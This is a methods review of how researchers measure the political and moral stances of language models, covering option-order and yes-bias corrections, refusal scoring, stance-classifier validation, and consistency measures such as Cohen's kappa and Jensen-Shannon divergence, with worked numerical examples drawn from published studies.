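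Later work has mostly confirmed that the format matters, but the political lean has not disappeared. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) added statements from the World Values Survey to the 62 propositions. They put all 89 to eleven models in 30 ways each, including reversed wordings, and collected 88,110 answers, nearly all of them free text. Fine-tuned models still leaned left, but the Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some, such as GPT-3.5. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), however, the fine-tuned model studied gave balanced text for all 84 open-ended prompts, and the paper suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forcing a choice.

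One balanced model isn't enough to establish what the others would do. Forced choice is also a legitimate way to measure how a model answers when users insist that it pick a side, as some do. But it is a mistake to report that answer as the model's default.

### Option order

A model may prefer the first option, or the letter A, regardless of the option's content. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and income. All the models substantially favored or avoided the letter A, and the smaller ones often chose the same letter almost every time. GPT-2 would have seemed to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population, depending on which answer came first.

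*Counterbalancing* corrects for a model's bias toward an option's position or letter by presenting the options in every order equally often. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 when the options are "A. Yes, B. No", and 0.50 when they are "A. No, B. Yes". The counterbalanced score is the average, 0.65, whereas using only the first order would give 0.80. Half the difference, 0.15, measures the bias toward the first option. Keeping the letters in place and moving only the answers balances both position and letter.

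Two options have two possible orders and four have 24, but using all 24 is rarely necessary. Rotating the list one step at a time gives four orders, in which every option appears once in every position. For a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", only the original and the reversed order make sense. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale for half of its samples, and the average answers in the two orders differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model was small, with 3.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and tended to choose later options. Counterbalancing requires no extra prompts if the researcher already plans to repeat each prompt, because half of the repeats can use the other order.

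After counterbalancing, the base models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' test gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question. Most of the apparent differences between them had come from the order of the options and the letters labelling them. The fine-tuned models varied more from question to question. But the questions asked about things a language model doesn't have, such as a sex, an income or health insurance, so it is not surprising that the answers showed little beyond a habit of choosing by order or letter. The result is weaker evidence about topics such as euthanasia, on which a model may well have a consistent stance.

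Counterbalancing also can't distinguish a neutral model from one that always picks the first option, since both score 0.5. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, recommend also reporting how often the model's choice changes when the options swap places. In their own benchmark, each question offers two courses of action in a fixed order, and the score is the share of answers that favor one designated value. The second option expressed that value in 129 of the 141 questions where an automatic check could tell which option did, so any model that tends to pick the second option would score higher than it should. The researchers used a fixed order after a small pilot found no substantial order effect, but they did not keep the pilot's details. They plan to rerun some of the models with both orders.

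### Saying yes whatever the question

Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with any statement *acquiescence*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the effect at around 10% in people. Models do not reliably share it. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models and found no general human-like pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the larger test in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found a lean toward "no" in English. In its own tests, some models strongly favored "yes" and others "no". In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), nine models voted on 48 real Swiss referendum questions, and two of them voted no on 83–94%, regardless of the political direction of the proposal. A one-sided selection of referendums would have made those two models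 look strongly ideological.

The standard check is to compare questions where "yes" means support with reverse-worded ones, where it means opposition. Let F be the share of "yes" answers to the first kind, and R the share to the second. Then:

- support = 0.5 + (F − R) / 2
- pull toward "yes" = (F + R) / 2 − 0.5

Suppose a model says yes to 90% of the questions where "yes" means support and 50% of those where "yes" means opposition. Its support is 0.70 and its pull toward "yes" is 0.20. If three of the four questions on the topic were of the first kind, a plain average across all four would raise the support score to (3 × 0.90 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.80. To correct for the uneven mix, the researcher can average each kind separately and give the two averages equal weight.

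Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied the same logic to 56 models. They gave the models a 300-item personality questionnaire that contains statements such as "I worry about things" and reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". Among about 21,000 people, those who agreed more with one kind of statement agreed less with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. Five of the models gave the same number for every statement.

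Response bias accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the differences between respondents, where r is this correlation. For neuroticism, r was 0.68 among models and −0.82 among people, so the share was 84% for models and 9% for people. Across the five traits, it was 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

These percentages describe the differences *between* models, though Didenko and colleagues misread them as shares of the variance in models' responses. The models had fairly similar personality scores, so even a moderate bias would account for most of the differences between them. The questionnaire also includes statements such as "I like to go to parties", which give a language model little basis for an answer. Habit may matter less when a model has more to base its answer on. Meyer and colleagues did not test political or moral values. Their finding is most worrying for rankings of models, where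 a small difference in bias can look like a difference in values.

The bias went in both directions, so a general tendency to please users doesn't explain it. On average, the bias was about half as large in the ten proprietary models as in the open-weight ones. It also made poor questionnaires seem highly reliable. Across 29 personality and risk measures, this happened with those that had few or no reversed items, while agreement between items fell to about zero on balanced ones.

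A reversed question has to be a true opposite of the original. Faulborn and colleagues had GPT-4 reverse a statement that it is *good* to have a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections. GPT-4 wrote that it is *crucial* to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. Someone who dislikes strongmen but finds "crucial" too strong would disagree with both statements, and so would seem to say no to everything.

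*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that reversing the question and the option order may still not be enough. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models, in more than 1.3 million calls. One test asked either whether the model approved of an action or whether it opposed it, with "yes" printed first half the time. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, where −1 is the strongest possible pull toward "no". About three quarters of this pull was a preference for the word "no", and the rest was a preference for the option printed last. Most of the pull disappeared when the model reasoned before answering.

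GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased on the same test, with a pull of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model strongly preferred whichever answer affirmed the question (0.42). A yes-or-no format combines any pull toward affirming and any pull toward the word "no" into a single number, so the two can cancel out.

These pulls were largest on the dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and almost vanished where it had a firm stance. So a topic score of 0.9 is fairly safe, but a score of 0.55 could come mostly from these pulls. Free-text answers are one way to check the uncertain topics. When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words, two judge models agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never placed the same answer on opposite sides.

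### Refusals

Suppose a model gives 60 answers that support euthanasia, 20 that oppose it and 20 refusals. If the researcher drops the refusals, the score is 60 / 80 = 0.75. If the researcher counts them as neutral, it is (60 + 0.5 × 20) / 100 = 0.70. The difference of 0.05 is as large as the standard error of many topic scores, and collecting more answers will not make it smaller. The choice of rule can also change a ranking. A second model with 73 supporting and 27 opposing answers scores 0.73 under either rule, so it ranks behind the first model if refusals are dropped and ahead of it if they count as neutral.

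Dropping refusals measures which side the model takes when it takes one, while counting them as neutral measures the average stance users receive, which is usually what a topic score should describe. Dropping refusals also produces extreme scores from very little data. For example, a model that refuses 95 times and supports euthanasia five times would score 1.0.

Refusals can also depend on the wording. A model might answer "Should euthanasia be legal?" but refuse "Should doctors who perform euthanasia go to prison?" Dropping the refusals would then leave mostly questions where "yes" means support for euthanasia, and undo the balance the reversed questions were meant to provide. It helps to average the answers to the original and reversed questions separately, as long as each set has enough answers left.

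Deciding what counts as a refusal matters as much as the rule. Many answers begin with a disclaimer about being an AI and then argue for one side, and those should count as taking that side. An answer that presents both sides is neutral. Faulborn and colleagues left neutral answers in the total and removed only unrelated ones, while IssueBench has a separate label for refusals. An answer in the wrong format or cut off by the length limit is a technical failure, and the researcher should rerun the prompt.

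Whichever rule a study uses to score refusals, it should report the refusal rate for each topic so that readers can recompute the score. In Wang and colleagues' test of Llama 2 models, refusal rates ranged from 51% for the smallest model to under 10% for the largest, so the same rule could affect their scores very differently.

### Classifying free text

IssueBench is a good example of how to validate a stance classifier. Two of its authors labeled 500 responses on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. "Mostly pro" meant a response that overwhelmingly favored one side but briefly mentioned the other. The two authors disagreed on only 14, and a third author decided those. Röttger and colleagues then tested 13 models as judges with eight prompt setups each, some with instructions of up to 380 words. The best was Llama 3.1 70B, with a macro F1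 of 0.77.

For each label, F1 combines how often the judge was right when it gave the label with how often it gave the label when it should have. It is low if either rate is low. Macro F1 is the average over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. When the researchers merged "only" and "mostly", the macro F1 rose to 0.88. The judge almost never confused "pro" with "con".

The effect of the remaining errors depends on the scoring. Confusing "only pro" with "mostly pro" changes nothing if both count as 1, but it moves the response's score by 0.25 if they count as 1 and 0.75. With this judge, the simpler scale loses some detail but is more reliable. The published figure may also slightly overstate the judge's performance, because the best of 104 combinations of model and prompt probably did a little better on those 500 responses than it would on others. Testing that combination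 on a freshly labeled sample would remove this bias.

Accuracy alone can mislead when most responses have the same label. For the Political Compass essays, GPT-4's labels matched the human ones on 99–100% of 200 responses, but labeling every response "disagree" would have been right 79% of the time. Simple text matching can fail badly even on multiple-choice questions. In Wang and colleagues' test, it identified the answer correctly in 55% of the written replies, while a small model trained on 1,000 hand-labeled examples reached 99%.

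Faulborn and colleagues' first classifier, an off-the-shelf model, performed poorly, so they trained it on 1,320 answers that one of them had labeled. They then discarded every answer it classified with less than 90% confidence. This raised macro F1 to 0.93 but removed about a third of the data. Hedged answers are harder to classify than blunt ones, so they were probably discarded more often, which may make models look more opinionated than they are. Sending the uncertain answers to a human or a stronger judge avoids this problem.

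### Correcting for the classifier's errors

If a researcher knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the totals without knowing which answers it got wrong. The correction uses two rates from the hand-labeled sample. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly supporting answers that the classifier labels as support, and *specificity* is the share of all other answers that it does not label as support.

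Suppose the classifier labels 50% of the answers on a topic as support, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. It catches 95% of the supporting answers and wrongly adds 20% of the others, so:

0.50 = 0.95 × true share + 0.20 × (1 − true share)

Solving this gives a true share of 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. To check, take 100 answers of which 40 are supportive. The classifier finds 38 of them and adds 12 of the other 60, which makes 50. In general:

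true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.75 increases the chance error in the observed share by a third, and the two rates are estimates with their own error. If the hand-labeled sample has only 60 answers that aren't supportive, a specificity of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.05. The corrected share would be 0.36 if the specificity were one standard error lower, at 0.75, and 0.44 if it were one standard error higher, at 0.85.

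The formula also assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on every topic, which is doubtful. It may classify answers about capitalism accurately but misread irony about a political scandal. IssueBench's 500 labels are enough to estimate overall error rates, but they come to fewer than three per issue, far too few to correct the results for any single issue. A researcher studying a particular topic should label extra answers on it. A single classifier's errors also don't average out as the number of answers grows.

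A corrected share below zero is impossible, and it may mean that the assumed error rates are wrong for the topic. With the rates above, an observed share of 0.15 would give a true share of −0.07, because the classifier should label at least 20% of the answers as support even if none are. Either chance made the observed share unusually low, or the specificity on this topic is higher than 0.80.

With three labels, the researcher needs a table showing how often answers of each true stance receive each label. Of 100 neutral answers, for example, the classifier might label 85 neutral, 10 supportive and 5 opposed. With the rows for support and opposition, this row gives three equations for the three true shares. The corrected topic score is the resulting share of supportive answers plus half the share of neutral answers.

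## Measuring consistency across paraphrases and related questions

Researchers also measure how similar a model's answers are across paraphrases of one question and across different questions on the same topic, because a topic score doesn't show how steady the answers are. Both comparisons need a measure of how far apart the answers are, and the choice of measure can determine which model looks more consistent.

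### Counting matching answers

The simplest measure is the share of paraphrases that get the most common answer. If a model says yes to four wordings of a question and no to the fifth, the share is 80%. With five wordings and two possible answers, at least three answers must match, so the share can't fall below 60%, and a model that tossed a coin each time would average 69%. With only two wordings, the same model would average 75%, so results from different numbers of paraphrases are hard to compare. Counting matching pairs of wordings, which gives six out of ten in the four-to-one example, avoids this problem because half the coin-tossing model's pairs would match on average, however many wordings there were.

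A high share can also come from a model that gives nearly the same answer to everything. If a model said yes 90% of the time at random, whatever the question, about 90% of its answers would match the most common one. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two answers would match if both were drawn independently at random from the model's overall mix of answers. For a model that answers yes 90% of the time, this is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If its answers to two wordings match 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For a model that answers yes half the time, the expected agreement is 0.50, so the same 90% match rate gives a kappa of 0.80.

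Match rate and kappa can give quite different impressions of consistency. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each, all written by GPT-4o-mini. The models answered "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature zero. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the answers matched the most common one, and kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67. Match rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were somewhat lower but still high, while kappa was only 0.31 for both.

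Those two models also matched each other's answers on 93% of the prompts, as one would expect if both answered yes to nearly everything. If so, their low kappas are weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, because a few changed answers are enough to lower kappa when almost all the others are the same. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that training methods and reasoning design matter more than model size, but the sizes of four of the five models are not public.

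Some changes in answers may also be reasonable, because a paraphrase can differ slightly in meaning from the original question. One author checked all the paraphrases and corrected about 7% of them, but the published example still shows such a difference. The original question is whether higher education should be free for students, and one paraphrase is whether people support "publicly funded college education for all citizens". Someone who wants generous public funding and a small tuition fee could answer no to the first and yes to the second.

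A model that agrees with every statement passes any paraphrase test, so it helps to include reversed statements too. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) took 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, online questionnaires that match voters with parties. They paired each statement with three paraphrases, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning but no "not". For a sample of 50 statements, six students answered some of the same versions as the models.

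On paraphrases, Llama 2 70B had a kappa of 0.89, close to the students' 0.90, while the other five models scored between 0.52 and 0.66. Negating a statement should flip the answer, so a strongly negative kappa is good. The students scored −0.69 on negated statements, while the models scored only −0.10 to −0.36. Even Llama 2 70B often failed to change its answer when the statement's meaning was reversed. These are old models, but the result is a good reason not to rely on paraphrases alone to measure consistency.

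### The Jensen-Shannon measure

Counting top answers ignores how certain a model is, so Moore and colleagues compared answer probabilities. They translated each answer into probabilities of support and opposition. They then used a method described by Nielsen (2019) to find the centre of a set of answers, which is the distribution with the smallest average divergence from those in the set. The inconsistency score is the average distance of the answers from this centre, so 0 means all the distributions are identical.

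The distance is based on the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. To compare two distributions P and Q, the researcher takes their midpoint M and computes how far each is from M, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P, M) = sum over all answers of p × ln(p / m)

Here p and m are the probabilities of an answer under P and M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of D(P, M) and D(Q, M).

Suppose a model is certain of support in one wording and certain of opposition in the other. The centre is then 0.5 for each side, and the midpoint between the first answer and the centre is 0.75 for support and 0.25 for opposition. The calculation for that answer is:

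- from the answer to the midpoint: ln(1 / 0.75) = 0.288
- from the centre to the midpoint: 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.144
- average of the two: 0.216
- square root: 0.46

The other answer is equally far from the centre, so the score is 0.46, the maximum that Moore and colleagues report for two possible answers. Their other published maximum, 0.56, is for three possible answers and occurs when a model is certain of a different answer in each of three wordings.

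The printed formula has no square root, and without it the maximums would be 0.22 with two answers and 0.32 with three. The root probably comes from SciPy, a widely used Python library whose standard function for this calculation returns the root by default. SciPy's documentation includes the comparison between certainty and an even split, and gives the result as 0.4645. Anyone who programs the measure from the printed formula will get much lower scores than the published ones. Adding a neutral option also changes how a score should be read, since 0.19 is 41% of the maximum with two answers but 34% with three.

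Applying the measure to a few pairs of answers shows what it counts as consistent:

| Probability of support in two wordings | Same top answer? | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.00 | No | 0.46 |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | No | 0.12 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | No | 0.04 |
| 0.99 and 0.75 | Yes | 0.15 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | Tied | 0.00 |

A model whose probability for one of two answers falls from 0.55 to 0.45 changes sides, yet by its Jensen-Shannon score it appears about four times as consistent as a model that falls from 0.99 to 0.75 and doesn't change sides. Moore and colleagues chose this deliberately, to distinguish a model that is undecided every time from one that is certain of opposite answers. Counting top answers can't separate the two when the undecided model's top answer changes. But for someone who wants to know whether a stance will survive rewording, the change from 0.55 to 0.45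 matters more. Reporting the share of pairs with the same top answer alongside the Jensen-Shannon score takes no extra model calls.

### What Moore and colleagues found in 2024

Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Cohere's Command R, a Japanese model from Stability AI, and the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi. Most had between 34 and 70 billion parameters, but the researchers also tested smaller versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They randomized the order of the answer options because most of the smaller models chose options in certain positions more often.

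The main results cover the 28 controversial American topics in English. Fine-tuned Llama 3 70B had a mean topic inconsistency of 0.19, with topics ranging from 0 to 0.45. Its base version had a mean of 0.12 and a range of only 0.07 to 0.20. The human participants had a mean of 0.29 and a range of 0 to 0.44. Fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum. The base version scored about 0.1 and 0.2 on the same topics.

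The large models were about as consistent as the human participants or more so across paraphrases and related questions. Moore and colleagues had expected less consistency, partly because of earlier results from smaller models. Letting the models abstain made little difference.

However, the comparison with people favors the models. The 165 online workers who took part spent a median of 2.5 minutes. Of these workers, 84 each answered related questions about a single topic, an average of three people per topic, and the other 81 answered paraphrases. They all had to choose yes or no, whereas the models' scores came from probabilities. A person who leans 55% toward yes in one wording and 55% toward no in the next may well answer "yes" and then "no", which scores 0.46, while a model with the same leanings scores 0.04.

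Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated human inconsistency. When they used a measure based only on top answers, the gap between people and models shrank. The human mean of 0.29 is also close to the 0.27 that someone would score by answering four of five questions on one side and the fifth on the other. That much inconsistency doesn't seem unusual for questions that differ in meaning.

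The students in Ceron and colleagues' test were more consistent than most of the models on paraphrases and much more consistent on reversed statements. Only six students took part, but their results show how much a human baseline depends on who participates and which measure the researcher uses. The claim that a model is as consistent as people is weak unless both answer in the same format. A fairer comparison would sample one answer from the model for each question and score those answers the same way as a participant's.

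### Why base models looked more consistent

Moore and colleagues generally found base models more consistent than fine-tuned ones. On related questions, fine-tuned Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 60% higher than the base version's. The paper contradicts itself on Llama 3's consistency across paraphrases. In the text, the fine-tuned version is 33% less consistent than the base version, but a figure caption lists Llama 3 as the exception to the general finding.

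This could mean that fine-tuning makes a model's values less coherent, but it could also mean that base models are less certain. A base model whose support moved between two thirds and one third would score 0.12, the mean for base Llama 3, even though its top answer changed every time. If fine-tuning only made each answer more certain, so that two thirds became eight ninths and one third became one ninth, the score would rise to 0.31 without any change in the top answers.

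Extra certainty would also explain why fine-tuned models' scores vary so much between topics. Making a base model nearly certain of its answers pushes the score toward 0 if those answers all lean the same way, as they might on women's rights, and toward 0.46 if they lean in different directions, as they might on euthanasia. Llama 3's scores fit this pattern, since the base version's stay between 0.07 and 0.20 while the fine-tuned version's cover almost the whole scale.

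The base model's narrow range of scores, from 0.07 to 0.20, is evidence that it was often uncertain. If all its answers were nearly certain, a topic would score close to 0 when they agreed and 0.27 or more when even one answer out of five favored the opposite side. The scores don't show whether the top answers changed, because a shift from 0.99 to 0.75 in the probability of the same answer also produces a score in this range.

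Other studies suggest that base models take few clear positions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after counterbalancing, base models gave nearly equal probability to every option, although the questions were about personal facts, which a model lacks. Ceron and colleagues got no reliable answers from base models. They counted an answer as reliable only if the model clearly favored one side across 30 sampled answers and still favored it when they changed the wording. An undecided model fails this test but scores well on the Jensen-Shannon measure. Base models also follow instructions poorly, which may explain some of the failures.

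Lower certainty is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the gap, though we can't tell how much from the published averages. Researchers with the original probabilities could check by comparing how often the top answer changes in each version and how far the probabilities are from 0.5. Until then, the result is poor evidence that base models have more coherent values or that fine-tuning makes values less coherent.

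### Related questions that deserve different answers

Related questions can reasonably get different answers, as the five questions on euthanasia in ValueConsistency show. Slightly shortened, they are:

- Is euthanasia morally acceptable?
- Should euthanasia be legalized?
- Should individuals have the right to decide when and how they die?
- Could euthanasia be misused if it were legal?
- Could legalizing euthanasia lead to a slippery slope and involuntary euthanasia?

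A supporter who worries about abuse could say yes to all five. The last two answers would count as opposition, and the supporter would score 0.44, almost as inconsistent as possible. Fine-tuned Llama 3's score of about 0.4 could therefore reflect either a sensible position or a habit of saying yes.

Affirmative action, another of the four least consistent topics, has similar questions about whether the policy *can* lower standards or lead to reverse discrimination. The women's rights questions are about whether women should receive equal pay for equal work and whether the law should protect them from discrimination at work. Few people who support women's rights would say no to either, so there is little room for inconsistency. Part of the difference in consistency between euthanasia and women's rights therefore comes from the questions.

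A habit of saying yes can't explain all the results. "Sex Education" was one of the four most consistent topics, and judging by the wording, "yes" means support in two of its four questions and opposition in the other two. A model that said yes to all four would have received the maximum inconsistency score of 0.46, so the models must have responded to the content of the questions, at least on this topic.

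Moore and colleagues warned in the first version of their paper that topic inconsistency "may not be a reasonable measure", because the questions on one topic may be less similar than those on another. The later version omits this warning, but the problem remains. Testing the questions on a few people from each side also helps here. Dropping the questions on which people from the same side disagree leaves a narrower topic, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, and makes the score easier to understand.

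The choice of questions also affects the comparison between controversial and uncontroversial topics. Fine-tuned Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across questions on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, as on controversial ones. GPT-4o had the smallest gap, at about 17%. But "yes" means support much more often in the uncontroversial questions, so any tendency to say yes would widen the gap. Paraphrases are better evidence here because "yes" means the same thing in every wording of a question. Models were also more consistent across paraphrases on uncontroversial topics, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

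Grouping questions by policy area can reveal patterns that an overall political label hides. Ceron and colleagues sorted their statements into eight areas and kept only those on which a model passed all the consistency tests. The larger models' answers favored environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, usually left-wing positions, but also law and order, usually a right-wing one. Their answers showed no clear stance on restricting migration. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models have political biases but no consistent worldview.

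That conclusion depends on judging models by the standard of a political party. Many voters want both a generous welfare state and strict policing, which is not a sign of confusion. If a model passes the filter's tests on only a few statements about migration, its stance on migration is unknown, so Ceron and colleagues marked every policy area where fewer than six statements remained. The filter also makes a model's views look firmer than they would in ordinary use, because it removes the statements on which its answers vary. Anyone who filters this way should publish the share of questions kept for each topic.

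### Whether longer reasoning helps

*Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning before answering makes models more consistent. It used a survey called POBs, which covers 20 topics with 12 to 38 questions each. Ten models answered each question five times on a five-point scale, with an option to refuse. They did this under three instructions: answer directly, reason first, or reason, review the reasoning and reconsider the answer.

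Reasoning before answering made repeated answers to the same question less similar in nine of the ten models, though mostly by a small amount. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.99 to 0.96 on a reliability scale where 1 means identical answers, and to 0.93 when it also reconsidered. This may be because each new chain of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

Reasoning and reconsidering slightly improved consistency across questions on the same topic. Kour and colleagues scored each answer from −1 to 1, averaged the repeated answers to each question, and defined topic consistency as 1 minus the standard deviation between questions. Compared with direct answers, reconsidering increased topic consistency by an average of 0.04 across the ten models. It rose in every model except GPT-4o, where it fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

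The index has the same weakness as the Jensen-Shannon measure, in a more extreme form. A model that always chooses the neutral option scores a perfect 1. If all the questions are scored in the same direction, a model that answers "agree" to half of them and "disagree" to the other half scores 0.5. A model that takes the same sides but answers "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" scores 0.

Kour and colleagues report that models with stronger opinions were much less consistent, and that newer models were both more opinionated and less consistent than older ones. At least part of this follows from the formula, because making every answer twice as strong also doubles the standard deviation. One way to check is to divide the spread between questions by the average strength of the answers. The figures below are for direct answers:

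| Older and newer model | Strength of answers | Spread between questions | Spread divided by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 2.5 and 3 | 0.51, 0.65 | 0.43, 0.55 | 0.84, 0.85 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 0.43, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.46 | 1.16, 1.02 |
| IBM Granite 3 and 3.2 | 0.47, 0.69 | 0.44, 0.58 | 0.94, 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 3.3 70B | 0.43, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.64 | 0.91, 0.81 |

The newer models were about as consistent as the older ones, or more so, relative to the strength of their answers. This adjustment for strength is rough because the strength figures cover all 20 topics, while the spread covers only those with two opposing sides. The two Llama models also differ greatly in size. Even so, the table gives little evidence that models are becoming less coherent, though it does support the finding that they are becoming more opinionated, at least on this survey.

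### Newer models

Recent models mostly give the same answer when only the wording changes. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model reached the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs, both with and without reasoning. Overall, 48 of 50 pairs matched without reasoning and 46 of 50 with it, a difference too small to show that reasoning affects consistency. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

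With only ten pairs, a model that matches on nine could easily have a true match rate of 70%. The clinical test in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* is stronger evidence. It used ten paraphrases of each ethically loaded phrase, and some paraphrases changed every word. Even then, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely changed their decisions. Some of the mismatches in Madur's test may also be due to chance, because up to 7 of 100 verdicts varied between three repeats of the same prompt, depending on the model and setting.

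*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine models, including GPT-5, and reports that their political stances also seldom changed between paraphrases. But on some topics, five of the nine changed their stance. An average over all topics would hide these changes, so consistency scores are most useful when researchers report them by topic.

A model's individual answers can change without altering its overall result. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models voted on parliamentary motions under differently worded instructions. The smaller models sometimes switched their votes, but the models' overall political positions stayed much the same. Switches in opposite directions partly cancel when a score combines many motions, but they are less likely to do so in a topic score based on four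 questions.

Small effects are the most vulnerable to wording, even in the newest models. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely large language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence. The prompts included a tweet that tagged an AI company, to test whether a model's estimate rose when the company was its own developer. The study used a plain, a formal and a casual wording. With the plain wording, GPT-5.5's estimate was 0.012 lower when the tweet tagged OpenAI (95% confidence interval −0.015 to −0.009). With the casual wording, it was 0.010 higher (0.003 to 0.016).

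Either wording alone would have looked like solid evidence of a bias in GPT-5.5, but the two biases were in opposite directions. The average over the three wordings was about −0.002. Repeating one wording thousands of times would have narrowed GPT-5.5's interval without revealing that the direction depended on the wording. Claude Opus 4.8 favored Anthropic in all three wordings, by 0.013 to 0.045.

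## Checking whether stances carry over to other formats, roles, languages and framings

A model that supports euthanasia in every wording of a multiple-choice question may still oppose it in an essay, in Japanese, or when advising a patient's family. To check, a researcher changes one condition while keeping the content of the questions the same, then measures separately how much each model's score shifts and whether the ranking of models changes.

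Scores can change a lot without changing how models rank, and small changes can reorder models whose scores are close. Suppose three models score 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 on a topic in English, and 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 in German. Every score has dropped by 0.10, but the ranking is the same. If the models instead score 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 in English, a drop of 0.03 for the first and a rise of 0.03 for the third are enough to reverse the order. Researchers need stable scores to describe a single model, but they can still compare models if all the scores move together. As with paraphrases, they also need to know how much answers vary by chance under identical conditions.

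### Ratings, choices and free text

The largest comparison of formats is in *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), which put 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open-weight models, 15 of them base models. The situations range from everyday quarrels to conflicts over how to deploy AI, and each comes with two to five responses written in advance. Each model first rated every response separately, then chose between responses in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. It also wrote its own answer to each situation without seeing the prepared ones.

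Ratings predicted choices fairly well. A typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. This result covers only 17 configurations, because the other 18 gave too few usable answers. Ten of the 17, all fine-tuned models, passed every check the researchers had set in advance, such as showing the same direction of effect in at least three of the four collections of situations.

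For the free answers, the researchers used a classifier to score how strongly each one supported or opposed ten basic values, such as benevolence and security. They then ranked the values for each model in each format. The median rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. In one situation, the Chinese model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, preferred a different response in all eight of its comparisons, and wrote about legal options and safety in its free answer.

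Part of the drop for free text probably comes from the measurement, so it isn't clear evidence that models express different values when they write freely. Models rate and choose between the same prepared responses, so both formats share the same value labels, but free text needs new ones. The main classifier found no value in 47% of the free-text answers, while three of the four alternatives found at least one in 97%. No configuration had enough labelled text to meet the researchers' standard in all four collections, so they treat these correlations as exploratory.

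When models later had to choose between their own free answer and a prepared one, they strongly preferred their own, with a median of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. This suggests that the free answers were more than noise, although style alone may explain the preference.

A model's stances may also depend on the length of its answers. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied five families of models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the short format, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. An algorithm designed to rate players in team games then estimated how much weight the model gave to each of 301 values, such as honesty and privacy. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments per dilemma, starting with the values it preferred most, and values that appeared earlier counted as more important. The weights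 from the two formats correlated only weakly, though the correlation was somewhat stronger for fine-tuned models than for base models.

Noise again explains some of this. Nair and Wang also had each model write its long answers ten times from the same prompts, and one model, OLMo 7B, showed little agreement even with itself. Random error in either measurement lowers the correlation between them, approximately as follows:

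observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Reliability here means how well a format's results correlate with those from a repeat of the same format. If the true correlation between a pair of formats is 0.90 and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.49. Comparisons between formats should therefore start by measuring the reliability of each one. The two formats compared also differed both in length and in what they recorded, since one recorded decisions and the other recorded the order of arguments.

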